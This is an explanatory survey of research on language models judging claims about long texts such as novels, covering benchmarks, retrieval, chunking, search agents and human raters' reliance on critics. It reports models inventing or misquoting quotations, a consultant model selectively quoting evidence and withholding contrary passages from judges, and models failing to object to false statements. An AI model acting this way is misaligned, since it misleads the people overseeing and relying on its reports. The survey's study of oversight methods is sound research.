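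The data are observational. No one tested the same question with its evidence moved further apart, so questions with dispersed evidence may be harder for some other reason. AI models also did much of the labeling, and the two that estimated reasoning depth gave the same figure for only 66% of questions. The paper tests none of the largest frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which it mentions as having million-token windows. The effects could be smaller in those models.

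### Trails of evidence that nobody planted

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions in *WILDTRACE* after finding the evidence, whereas most test writers think of a question first and then look for text to support it. The researchers divided long documents into overlapping windows, had language models list the people, events and quotations in each, and linked two facts only where the text supported the connection. They then searched the resulting networks for groups of distant facts that together support a conclusion, and based their questions on those groups.

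The resulting dataset, published in July 2026, has 481 questions about 214 sources: technical incident reports, lesser-known English fiction and Chinese literature. In an incident report, for example, the operating conditions, the design flaw and the missed safety check that together explain a disaster may be dozens of sections apart.

A question of this kind is easy to get wrong, since one passage may give the whole answer away. Chen and colleagues therefore put each candidate through several checks:

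- They asked strong models the question without the document. This eliminated 38% of the candidates.
- They removed each clue in turn, and rejected the question if the remaining clues still settled the answer.
- They showed a model each clue alone, and rejected the question if any single one was enough.
- They gave strong models all the clues together, and rejected the question if the models still couldn't answer it.

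These and other checks left 481 of 3,506 candidates. The 38% also shows how often a model can answer a question about a long document without reading it.

### Two people wrongly blamed

One question is about a work of fiction that is about 950,000 tokens long, seven times the length of Nora's novel. Answering it requires comparing two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty.

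In the earlier episode, about 9% of the way through, Jack Tanerton goes to sea. The Rector has written to forbid it, but Aunt Dean burns that letter and Jack's own farewell. The order never reaches Jack, but everyone concludes that he defied it, and he is nearly disinherited.

The other episode comes about 80% of the way through, some 670,000 tokens later. Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof that she is married. Then her husband, James West, returns with the marriage certificate. He had written to her in Ireland and been wounded in the war, so his silence was not desertion.

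Both people are cleared once the truth about the letters comes out, but a complete answer has to contrast the causes. Someone deliberately destroyed Jack's letters, whereas Mamie lacked a document and her husband's letters went astray.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did so and got 96.7% of the credit. Qwen3.7-Plus kept the shared theme of missing communication but merged the two stories into one general misunderstanding, and got 36.7%. GPT-5.1 recovered parts of the plot about the burned letters but missed most of Mamie's side, and got 45.7%.

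A critic with the same weakness, one that retained only the theme, would probably accept the claim "Jack and Mamie both suffer because a relative destroys their letters." The claim has the right people and the right theme, but only half of it is true.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models can often reach the relevant text but fail to preserve how its parts are related. The scores alone can't establish this, because a model that misses Mamie's side of the story may have found those passages and misused them, or never found them. Strong models could answer when they were given all the clues, so they can work out the relations. The difficulty seems to lie in finding the clues and relating them in the same pass over a very long text.

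### Results by pattern and by length

Of the 18 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 71.0%. Three AI judges compared each response with a list of required points and gave partial credit, so these figures are not the share of questions answered correctly. The judges didn't see the source, but on a sample of 60 responses their scores agreed fairly well with those of two experts (a correlation of about 0.85).

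Any system whose context window was too small for a source scored zero on it. This lowers the averages for all 18 systems, so the table covers only the six best. The first two score columns cover the shortest and longest sources, and the last combines all lengths up to a million tokens, weighted by the number of questions.

| Pattern | What the answer has to do | Up to 128,000 tokens | 724,000 to 1 million | All lengths |
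|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Find the person or event that meets several scattered conditions | 88% | 74% | 85% |
| Comparison | Set two cases side by side on the same point | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Forward chain | Carry the result of each step into the next | 83% | 72% | 70% |
| Abduction | Infer an unstated explanation from scattered signs | 89% | 71% | 69% |
| Time order | Put events in order when the text tells them out of order | 82% | 70% | 68% |
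| Causes | Gather the factors that led to one outcome | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| Counterfactual | Say what happened and what would have happened otherwise | 82% | 62% | 64% |

Intersection questions are the easiest, presumably because each condition gives the model something to search for and helps confirm the others. Counterfactual questions are the hardest, but they probably matter least to a critic, since summaries rarely say what would have happened if events had gone differently. Summaries make many claims about causes, motives and sequences of events, and the best systems of mid-2026 missed nearly a third of the available credit on questions about these.

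Length mattered, but scores did not fall steadily as sources got longer. The same six systems averaged 85% on sources of up to 128,000 tokens and 70% on sources of 128,000 to 181,000. Beyond that there was no clear trend. Averages for the longer groups ranged from 62% to 71%, with 71% for the group just below a million tokens. Each group has its own questions and documents, so the early drop may not be entirely due to length. Individual combinations of pattern and length contain too few questions to give reliable averages. On questions about causes, for instance, the six systems averaged 45% on eight questions at around 200,000 tokens and 76% on twelve questions near a million.

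Reports were not clearly easier than fiction. The difference was small for most of the leading systems, and its direction varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.7% on reports and 74.7% on English fiction, while GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% on reports and 71.5% on English fiction. A factual source therefore doesn't by itself make a critic reliable when the evidence is scattered. Chen and colleagues selected the questions in both groups for scattered evidence, so ordinary claims about a report may still be easier to check than ordinary claims about a novel.

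### Good summaries, lost characters

Two tests of 2025 add something about novels in particular, although their models are now old.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 40 novels. The models had to summarize each novel, give every character's last known location and estimate how much time passes in the story. Because there were no human answers to compare with, the researchers also had each model process the novel one chapter at a time, combined the results, and measured how closely the model's answers for the whole novel matched those combined results.

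On novels of more than 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's summaries had a similarity of 0.82 to its chapter-by-chapter versions, slightly higher than on the shortest novels. Its lists of locations scored only 0.09, compared with 0.17 on the shortest novels. Random pairs of answers scored 0.27 for summaries and zero for locations. The location scores were low even for short novels, so the chapter-by-chapter answers may also have been poor. Still, a model's ability to summarize a book well is weak evidence that it can check where every character is at the end, even though location is one of the easier kinds of state to track.

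Hamilton and colleagues also tested models on only the first quarter, half or three quarters of a novel. Removing the later chapters improved the answers, most of all when the question covered a short stretch of a very long book. So a model checking a claim about Nora's first chapters may do worse because the other thirty chapters are also in its context window.

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the length of the text and the number of paragraphs of evidence needed to answer a question. Its 4,000 questions about 83 public-domain novels each require one to four paragraphs of evidence from an excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the seven models averaged 86% on one-paragraph questions and 74% on four-paragraph questions. Doubling the length had a smaller effect, lowering the one-paragraph average to 82%. On four-paragraph questions at 128,000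 tokens, the average was 69%.

The strength of this test is that the researchers first gave all seven models only the relevant paragraphs and discarded every question that any model missed. Each model could therefore answer all the remaining questions without the rest of the novel, so most of the 31-point drop must come from putting the paragraphs back into the book. However, GPT-4o wrote the questions from those paragraphs alone, so a question with one answer there, such as "What did the captain hand her?", may have several in the full novel.

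### From answering questions to judging claims

Nearly all the results above are for answering questions, but a critic judges claims. Judging a claim is easier in some ways, because the claim names the people and events to look for and the critic only has to give a verdict. For example, a model had to work out the contrast itself to answer the question about Jack and Mamie, but it can reject the claim that a relative destroyed both sets of letters using only the passage that explains what happened to James's letters.

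But the wording of a false claim can also send a model to the wrong passages. "Who burned the letter?" leads it to the scene where the letter burns, while "Nora's sister burned the letter" leads it to every scene with the sister, perhaps including one where she burns something else. The claim also supplies an answer, which a model that has found no evidence can accept. Bernardelle and colleagues point out that verification often requires reconciling conflicting passages, which ordinary question answering requires less.

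A simple calculation shows why a question-answering score can't be read as a critic's accuracy. Suppose a critic finds and correctly uses the evidence for a share q of claims, and otherwise says "true" with probability a. Then

accuracy on true claims = q + (1 − q) × a

accuracy on false claims = q + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

When q is 75%, a critic that leans towards "true", with a at 0.8, gets 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones right. A critic that leans towards "false", with a at 0.2, gets 80% of true claims and 95% of false ones right. On the summary with 17 true claims and three false ones, the lenient critic raises about one false alarm and misses one error in five. The strict critic raises three or four false alarms and misses one error in twenty, although both read the source equally well. So results on questions can help predict which claims a critic will find hard, but they don't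 show whether its mistakes will be missed errors or false alarms.

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these tests to a critic's job. Two language models invented 795 pieces of backstory for characters in 13 books, and people who knew the books well labeled each as consistent with the story or not. One item has Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. One line of the novel is enough to refute this, but 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book.

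The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 65.1 (averaged over the two labels), while people scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 items. Each model worked either from memory or from about 20,000 tokens of retrieved excerpts, and Gemini's best score came from memory. No model received a whole book, so the models' scores don't measure how well they read one.

Without the book, most models called too many backstories consistent, but when given excerpts they tended to call too many contradictory, often over small or debatable points. When DeepSeek-R1 received excerpts, its score fell from 69.2 to 51.3 on consistent backstories and rose from 53.4 to 66.9 on contradictory ones. So changing how a model receives the source can turn it from lenient to strict.

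As in NoCha, many correct verdicts also rested on bad reasoning. Working from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 69% of the sample correctly but had valid reasons for only 43%. The human readers labeled 82% correctly and had valid reasons for 79%.

Other research doesn't support a general tendency to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on reworded two-answer questions about legal texts. For example, "Is this clause valid or void?" became "Is this clause valid?" In English, the second form increased negative answers by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid, so they favoured the word regardless of its meaning. The pattern didn't hold in German or Polish, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Competence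 on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that calibration can often remove this kind of bias by estimating it and correcting for it.

How a user asks also affects whether a model objects to a false statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements taken from exam questions. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for reading on the subject. Most of the models objected less often in the second case, and across all seven, about a third of the replies to such requests contained no objection. The statements were short and could be checked without a source text, so the figures don't carry over to novels. But a rater who asks a critic to improve a summary is making a request much like the student's, and would do better to ask whether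 each claim is true.

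## Retrieval, chunking, training and search compared with reading the whole source

A critic can use retrieval, chunking or search by an agent instead of reading all of Nora's novel at once. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge claims about long texts. All four approaches have improved results, though mostly on claims and questions that a small part of the source can settle.

### Retrieval: only the best-matching excerpts

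Karpinska and colleagues tried retrieval on all 1,001 NoCha pairs. They divided each book into excerpts averaging 285 words and ranked them against the claim with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 gives an excerpt points for each word it shares with the claim, and more points if the word is rare elsewhere in the book. For the claim that Nora turns down the post in Lisbon, an excerpt would get many points for containing "Lisbon" but almost none for "Nora". GPT-4o then judged the claim from the top 5, 25 or 50 excerpts. Fifty excerpts made up 17% of a book on average.

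| What GPT-4o received | Pair accuracy | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.2% | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 excerpts | 44.1% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| 50 excerpts | 49.7% | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| The whole book (617 pairs) | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |

On the roughly 350 pairs that every commercial model attempted, GPT-4o scored higher with the whole book (58.2%) than with 50 excerpts (51.0%), even though irrelevant text lowered its accuracy in the short-story test. Retrieval was much cheaper, at $330 in total for the three runs, compared with about $8,000 for running the six commercial models on full books.

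With five excerpts, GPT-4o accepted only a third of the true claims. It had to answer true or false, and a claim looks false when the excerpts don't support it. The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this effect. The five-excerpt scores are what it predicts if GPT-4o found and used the evidence for 24% of claims (q) and answered "true" to 13% of the rest (a). For the whole book, q is 53% and a is 52%. On this estimate, about 66 of the 90 points that GPT-4o scored on false claims with five excerpts came from answering "false" when it had found no evidence.

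At these rates, a critic would flag about 11 of the 17 true claims in the example summary with five excerpts, six with 50 excerpts, and four with the whole book. The rater can't clear most of these false alarms by checking a particular page, because the critic's only reason is that it found no support. Allowing a third verdict, "insufficient evidence", would make the critic's report more accurate but leave the same claims unresolved. The verdicts also depend heavily on how much text the checker sees. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), 57 of 132 verdicts changed when the same model, using the same prompt, received full passages.

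The next table breaks down the retrieval scores by how much of the book is needed to check a claim. The last column shows the combined score of the six commercial models when they had the whole book.

| Evidence needed | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts | Six models, whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| One passage | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
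| The whole book (global) | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% | 41.6% |

The pattern is as expected, but the top row covers only 15 pairs, so 73.3% is 11 pairs. The score on global claims with 50 excerpts is no worse than the six models' combined score with the full text. But GPT-4o was the best of the six, so its own full-text score on these claims was probably higher.

Karpinska and colleagues say global claims were difficult partly because of the order of the excerpts. GPT-4o received them in order of rank, so it couldn't tell from their order which event came first. Sorting them back into page order would be easy, but the scenes in between would still be missing.

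Better search helps models check claims about books. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each part of a book and combine the results into one summary. Their search model reads this summary along with the question, so it may recognize that "the new clerk" is Nora. On questions about Chinese detective novels, it found 72.5% of the needed passages in its top ten results, compared with 55.6% for the ordinary search model it was built from. On the 63 public NoCha pairs, the new search and the summary together raised Qwen2.5-72B's pair accuracy from 41.3% to 52.4% with ten excerpts. With the summary alone, Qwen scored 31.7%. These pairs are about classics that Qwen probably saw in training, and with only 63 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points.

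With a strong model, finding the passages can be harder than reading them. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a memory system for fiction writers, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 176 questions that each required several pieces of evidence. Given the right chapters, the model answered all of them correctly. When the system had to find the chapters itself, accuracy was about 10 points lower. The errors were concentrated in questions about a story's dramatic shape and the order in which it reveals things. These questions resemble global claims.

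### Chunking: many small checks

Chunking avoids the problem of choosing excerpts because the critic checks every part of the book. The critic classifies each chunk as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it, and then has to combine the results.

Suppose the critic flags a claim if any chunk contradicts it. Nora's novel makes 64 chunks of about 2,000 tokens. If each chunk wrongly reports a contradiction 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that the critic flags a true claim is

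1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

A check that is right on 99% of chunks would therefore flag about eight of the 17 true claims. Keeping false alarms to 5% of true claims would require an error rate per chunk below 0.08%.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster on a few vaguely worded claims, the critic will flag fewer true claims than this. But 1% may also be optimistic for a novel, where characters lie and circumstances change. For example, if the claim is that Nora gradually loses trust in her sister, she may still trust her completely in an early chapter, which looks like a contradiction when the model is given only that chapter.

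Several ways of merging or rechecking the verdicts reduce the 47%, at a price:

- **Require two contradicting chunks.** The figure falls to about 13%. However, if the novel gives Nora's age only once, just one chunk can contradict a wrong age, and the critic will miss the error.
- **Let support override contradiction.** This protects a true claim that has a clear supporting passage. But a false claim now passes if any chunk wrongly reports support, and at 1% per chunk that happens 47% of the time. The false alarms have become missed errors, which are worse for the rater.
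- **Check each flagged claim again.** If the second check wrongly upholds one false alarm in ten, the figure falls to 4.7%. If it also wrongly dismisses one real contradiction in ten, the critic loses a tenth of the errors it had caught. The second check should see more of the surrounding text, since the same model reading the same passage may well repeat its mistake.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides a document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. It then compares the strongest support for a claim with the strongest contradiction, instead of counting verdicts. A stray contradiction doesn't change the result if another chunk supports the claim more strongly. That helps with the claim about Nora's age but less with the one about her fading trust, which no single scene strongly supports. The method also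 marks a whole answer as unfaithful if one claim in it fails, so a single false alarm would make a 20-claim summary count as unfaithful.

Some claims can't be settled from any single chunk. For example, if a novel introduces a man mending a boat in chapter 2 and a witness in chapter 31, neither chunk can show that they are the same person. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) treats such claims as undecided and checks them against the full context in a second stage. This is sensible for a short document, but for a novel the second stage means either reading the whole book or relying on notes from the first stage, which may have omitted the detail about the boat.

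Smaller chunks make each check easier but split up the evidence. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), accuracy on short claims about Wikipedia was highest with chunks of 15 sentences and lower with fewer than five. That system checked each claim against only the five best chunks. If 15 sentences are about 300 words, Nora's novel has about 325 chunks. A critic that checked every claim against all of them, with a 1% error rate per chunk, would wrongly flag 96% of true claims.

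### Training on claims that models wrote

Another approach is to train models to read long sources better. To create training data for *CLIPPER*, Pham and colleagues collected 479 public-domain books and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet outline each chapter, listing its characters and five to seven main events. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each book. Claude then picked two or three events from the outlines and wrote a true claim, a nearly identical false one, and an explanation that cited the relevant chapters. Half the claims drew on a single chapter and half on at least two. GPT-4o then checked the claims against the outlines.

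In a sample checked by hand, 83% of these claims had no faults, compared with 27% of those Claude wrote directly from the full text. They cost 5 cents each, while NoCha's human-written claims cost about $1.70. The researchers then trained three small open models on 16,000 of the cheaper claims, always giving the model the full book.

| Model | Own test, before | Own test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
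|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| ProLong-8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |

The models learned to check the kind of claim they had practiced on. All three also improved on NoCha, but ended up only about seven points above guessing. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because the outlines keep only major events, while readers write about details the outlines omit. An outline is about a tenth as long as its book, so it would probably leave out how long an engagement lasted if the novel mentions it only once.

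ProLong scored about four points higher on both single-chapter and multi-chapter claims when it was trained only on single-chapter claims than when its training included multi-chapter ones. Pham and colleagues think that models this small struggle to reason across a book, so the result may not hold for large ones. On multi-chapter claims, the trained Qwen model accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones, and accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake.

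*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) tested the same idea on government reports, meeting transcripts, scientific papers and stories. GPT-4o summarized each document and wrote claims from the summary, some of which combined several linked facts. The hardest test used long financial reports from another collection, FinDVer. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.55 on this test before training. Training on any one type of synthetic claim raised it to 0.58 at best, while training on short claims written by people, without long documents, raised it to 0.61. Training on all of this data together gave 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B started at 0.66 and got slightly worse with every type of synthetic claim tried. GPT-4o scored 0.81 without any of this training.

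GPT-4o judged how well the explanations supported the model's answer, and by that measure they improved more reliably than the verdicts did. Better explanations could help a rater, but a more convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could also do harm.

The long-document detector that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 is much smaller and faster, and it caught 55% of the unsupported material in its test. To train it for long texts, they hid words in the second half of a document that also appeared in the first half, so the model had to use the first half to recover them. They then trained it to label each token of an answer as supported or unsupported by the source.

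The detector accepts 32,000 tokens, but in a separate test its underlying model used evidence reliably only up to about 2,000 tokens away and did poorly beyond 4,000. The detector missed 45% of the unsupported material, and its F1 score of 0.50 implies that a little less than half of what it flagged was really unsupported. It processes a 16,000-token input in about 32 milliseconds, so it could serve as a fast first filter for a stronger critic, but the unsupported material it missed would never reach the critic.

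### Search by agents

An agent that searches for "Lisbon" and finds a mention of a telegram can then search for the telegram. Three recent systems show what this kind of search can do.

**Recursive language models.** In the design that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced in *Recursive Language Models*, the model never receives the book directly. It works as follows:

1. The system stores the book in a Python session and tells the model how long it is, how it begins and how to access it.
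2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, for example to list the chapter headings or find a word.
3. The code can also send any part to another language model with a question, and can do this in a loop for every chapter.
4. The session stores the answers, and the model writes more code until it has a final answer.

To check the claim about Nora's trust, the model could describe how she treats her sister in each chapter, then compare the descriptions. This covers the whole book without putting it all in one context window.

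The main tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the questions about parts of the text. In one test, OOLONG, the model must sort a long list of short questions by type and then answer a question about the totals, so nearly every entry matters. At 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44.0% when it read the list directly and 56.0% as a recursive model. A harder version requires finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition. With only 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1% reading directly and 58.0% as a recursive model. On questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, too long for GPT-5 to read directly, the recursive model scored 91.3%.

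On the OOLONG tests, the recursive method needed its questions to the second model. Without them, GPT-5 scored 36.0% on the standard version, below its score from direct reading. The researchers observed that models limited in this way fell back on keyword rules. Costs varied widely, and the recursive method averaged $0.43 per OOLONG question, compared with $0.14 for direct reading, because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.

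*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the OOLONG test with other models. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0% to 42.1% with the recursive method. Kimi K2, which scored 86.6% by reading directly, dropped to 60.0%. Both did worse when the models they called could call further models.

*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches for words, skims and reads passages closely. It keeps a list of facts, each linked to its place in the text, and regularly checks what the list still lacks. The agent bases its final answer only on this list, so failed searches can't distort the answer. When it answered from its full search history instead, accuracy fell by almost eight points.

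SCOUT, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 78.7% on LooGLE-v2, which asks questions whose evidence is widely separated in code, financial, legal and game documents. Gemini 3 Pro read the documents directly and scored 68.5%, using nine times as many tokens as SCOUT. Sonnet 4.5 on its own scored 42.5%, but it processed so much less text than Gemini that it probably didn't receive the longest documents in full. Gemini outscored SCOUT by 71.1% to 63.9% on the text tasks of another test, ∞Bench, which includes novels.

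The token savings also shrink when there are many claims to check. SCOUT starts afresh for each question and uses 20,000 to 30,000 tokens each time, so checking 20 claims would take at least 400,000 tokens. Reading the novel once with all 20 claims in the prompt would take little more than 130,000, though a model may not judge 20 claims together as well as it judges them separately.

For *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent specifically on books, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. The agent searches by meaning or by exact words, opens the lines it selects, and writes notes before its 20,000-token window fills up. The notes then replace most of its history.

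On 4,708 questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens, training raised the MEMENTO agent's accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%. GLM-5.3, a model about a hundred times larger, got 69.3% as an agent with the same tools and 74.3% with the whole book in its context window. The whole-book run cost $1,270, or about 27 cents per question, compared with one cent for MEMENTO.

GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% as an agent, mostly because it rarely gave its answer in the required format. With the format corrected, it scored 57.1%, almost the same as the 56.7% it scored with full books. It was tested on at most 100 questions from each of the four datasets, with a 232,000-token window.

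### Does search remove the limit?

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for search. It points out that a system can always store a long source as a file and give the model a tool to read parts of it. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the context to roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens reduced accuracy little or not at all. The tests included questions across several financial reports or legal cases, and one that required collecting 32 numbers scattered through a text. Generating a token also costs 3.6 to 7 times as much after 256,000 tokens of context as after 16,000, depending on the model.

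The length of the source may hardly matter as long as the critic can search it, but comparisons of the same model with and without search give mixed results.

| Model and test | Reading directly | Searching or dividing the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LooGLE-v2 | 42.5% | 78.7% |
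| GLM-5.3, questions about books | 74.3% | 69.3% |

Search improved accuracy for the models that were poor at reading the whole source but reduced it for the two that were good at it. As models get better at reading long texts, search may therefore improve accuracy less or not at all, even if it remains cheaper. These are only five comparisons, though, and neither Kimi K2 nor GLM-5.3 was trained specifically for the search method it used. MEMENTO's results suggest that such training can matter a great deal.

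The opposing view is that an agent that searches a long text instead of reading it must decide what to look for and when to stop. The search terms are obvious for a claim about who sent Nora's letter. A claim that her trust fades is harder to search for, because the scenes that show it may not contain the word "trust". An agent can avoid guessing at search terms by running a query on every chapter, as a recursive model can, but then it has to process the whole text and still has to choose the right question for each chapter.

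None of the three systems was tested on judging claims about a book, so their results give no direct evidence about global claims or claims of absence. OOLONG's tasks come closest to testing a global claim because nearly all of the text matters. But each entry can be understood alone, whereas a cool greeting in a novel is significant only to a reader who remembers the earlier warm ones. SCOUT's developers acknowledge that their tests cover only sources in which a small part of the text is relevant to each question. *MiA-Signature* (2026) applies a search agent to NoCha's claims, but its instructions for the final verdict allow only "true" or "false", so the agent can't report that it found too little evidence to decide.

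Knowing when to stop is hardest for claims that something is absent from a book. An agent looking for Nora's age can stop when it finds the sentence that gives it. An agent checking whether she fights a duel may search for "duel", "pistols" and "challenge" and find nothing, but a novelist could describe a duel without using any of these words. SCOUT's check for missing information wouldn't solve this, because it uses only the question and the facts collected so far, and neither includes anything from unread chapters. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes deciding when to stop as an especially acute problem for recursive language models.

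An agent's own confidence is a poor guide too. MEMENTO was rewarded in training for stating its confidence accurately, and it tries again when its confidence is low. By the end of training, it gave low confidence to only 30% to 40% of its wrong answers, so most of its mistakes never led to another search. For the duel, a record of which chapters the agent has read would be more useful to a rater than its confidence.

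## What happens to people who rely on a critic's reading

A rater who hasn't read the novel must decide how much of a critic's report to believe, and the critic's accuracy alone isn't enough to decide this. Most claims in a decent summary are true, so a critic that wrongly flags only a small share of them can still flag more true claims than false ones.

The table compares two critics checking a summary with 20 claims, two of them false, assuming that each critic's mistakes are independent. One has GPT-4o's accuracy on NoCha, where it labeled 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false ones correctly. The other labels 95% of each kind correctly.

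| | GPT-4o's rates | 95% on both |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| False alarms, out of 18 true claims | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Share of reports that are right | 27% | 68% |
| Chance that at least one error goes unreported | 42% | 10% |

The first column shows how a 2024 model performed on claims that people wrote to be difficult, and the second is hypothetical.

In general, if a summary has F false claims and T true ones, and the critic flags a share c of the false claims and a share a of the true ones, then

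share of reports that are right = F × c / (F × c + T × a)

If only one of the 20 claims is false, the 95% critic on average catches 0.95 errors and raises 0.95 false alarms, so half of its reports are wrong. As summaries contain fewer errors, a larger share of the same critic's reports will be false alarms.

How the rater uses the reports matters as much as these rates. A rater who approves all 20 claims unread gets 18 right. A rater who accepts every verdict from a critic with GPT-4o's rates gets only 15.5 right on average, or 19 with the 95% critic. But a rater who can look up each flag and dismiss the false alarms gets 19.5 right with the weaker critic and 19.9 with the stronger. On these numbers, the weaker critic is more useful when the rater can check its reports than the stronger one is when the rater has to trust it.

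### What a quotation lets the rater check

As in the opening example, a rater can check a critic's flag in about a minute if it quotes a page, but must read the whole novel to confirm "no errors found."

A quotation can still mislead, and the easiest kind to catch is a quotation that isn't in the source. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Their complaints include five cases classed as misquoted or invented quotations. In one, a reviewer based on Gemini 3.0 misquoted the author and then argued that the author was wrong. A text search would expose this misquotation, and also the line that GPT-4o made up in NoCha.

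An accurate quotation may have nothing to do with the claim. Another expert complained that the AI had compared sentences that came from different parts of a manuscript and described different parts of the process. A search would find those sentences but wouldn't show this mismatch, so the rater has to read the text around them.

The hardest case is a passage that the source later overturns. Suppose that in chapter 5 Nora concludes that her father wrote the unsigned letter, and in chapter 29 her sister admits to writing it. A critic could dispute the true claim "Nora's sister wrote the letter" with an exact, relevant quotation from chapter 5. A rater who turns to that page will agree and delete the claim. The scientists met a milder version of this problem when the AI raised an objection that the paper's supplementary material answered. They noticed because they knew the subject and had the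 whole paper. A rater who hasn't read the novel has neither advantage.

People also skip checks they could easily make. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of made-up references in scientific papers, 76.7% of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. The sample is small and the question was about references, not quotations, but looking up a reference is about as easy as finding a quoted sentence. If a tool verified quotations automatically, the check wouldn't depend on raters' diligence.

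### Evaluators who could read the source

The most direct test of such critics is a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which model-written critiques helped evaluators find flaws in summaries. A person had planted a subtle flaw in some of the summaries, so the researchers knew what there was to find.

Evaluators found 45% of the planted flaws with the critiques and 27% without. The critiques didn't noticeably lower their standards. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted evaluators. Evaluators also found something to criticize in 78% of the summaries the model itself had written, up from 54% without the critiques.

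For this experiment, the researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Even the longest is about 3% of the length of Nora's novel, so the critic had little trouble with length, and the evaluators could read the passage themselves and throw out bad critiques. Together, the critic and the evaluators still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The result is good evidence that critiques help people who can check them, but it doesn't show what happens when the critic's reading is worse and the person can't check.

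### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked 21 human judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they couldn't see. In one setup, called debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the other, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. A tool marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

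| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 88% |

People can learn a lot about a text they haven't read, even from a model that may be arguing for the wrong answer. A rater with one critic is in a situation closer to consultancy than to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this point about anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

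The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, a nineteenth the length of Nora's novel. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the text, so it could read the stories fairly reliably. But the researchers' review of the judges' mistakes suggests that finding the right passage was a problem even in texts this short. In 67% of the debates that misled a judge, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a line from the story that clearly proved its case or refuted its opponent. Finding such a line in a book 19 times as long is presumably harder.

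In 26% of the misjudged debates, the right answer was hard to show with quotations. Global claims, such as the one about Nora's fading trust in her sister, are also hard to show this way.

In 74% of the cases where a single model misled the judge, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the model, which quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it. Khan and colleagues note that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the model is withholding it. An honest critic that has overlooked a passage puts its rater in the same position, and further questions won't bring out a passage the critic hasn't found.

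The researchers say their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a model could invent a story in which its answer is correct. They leave open whether the approach works when a question requires much more evidence.

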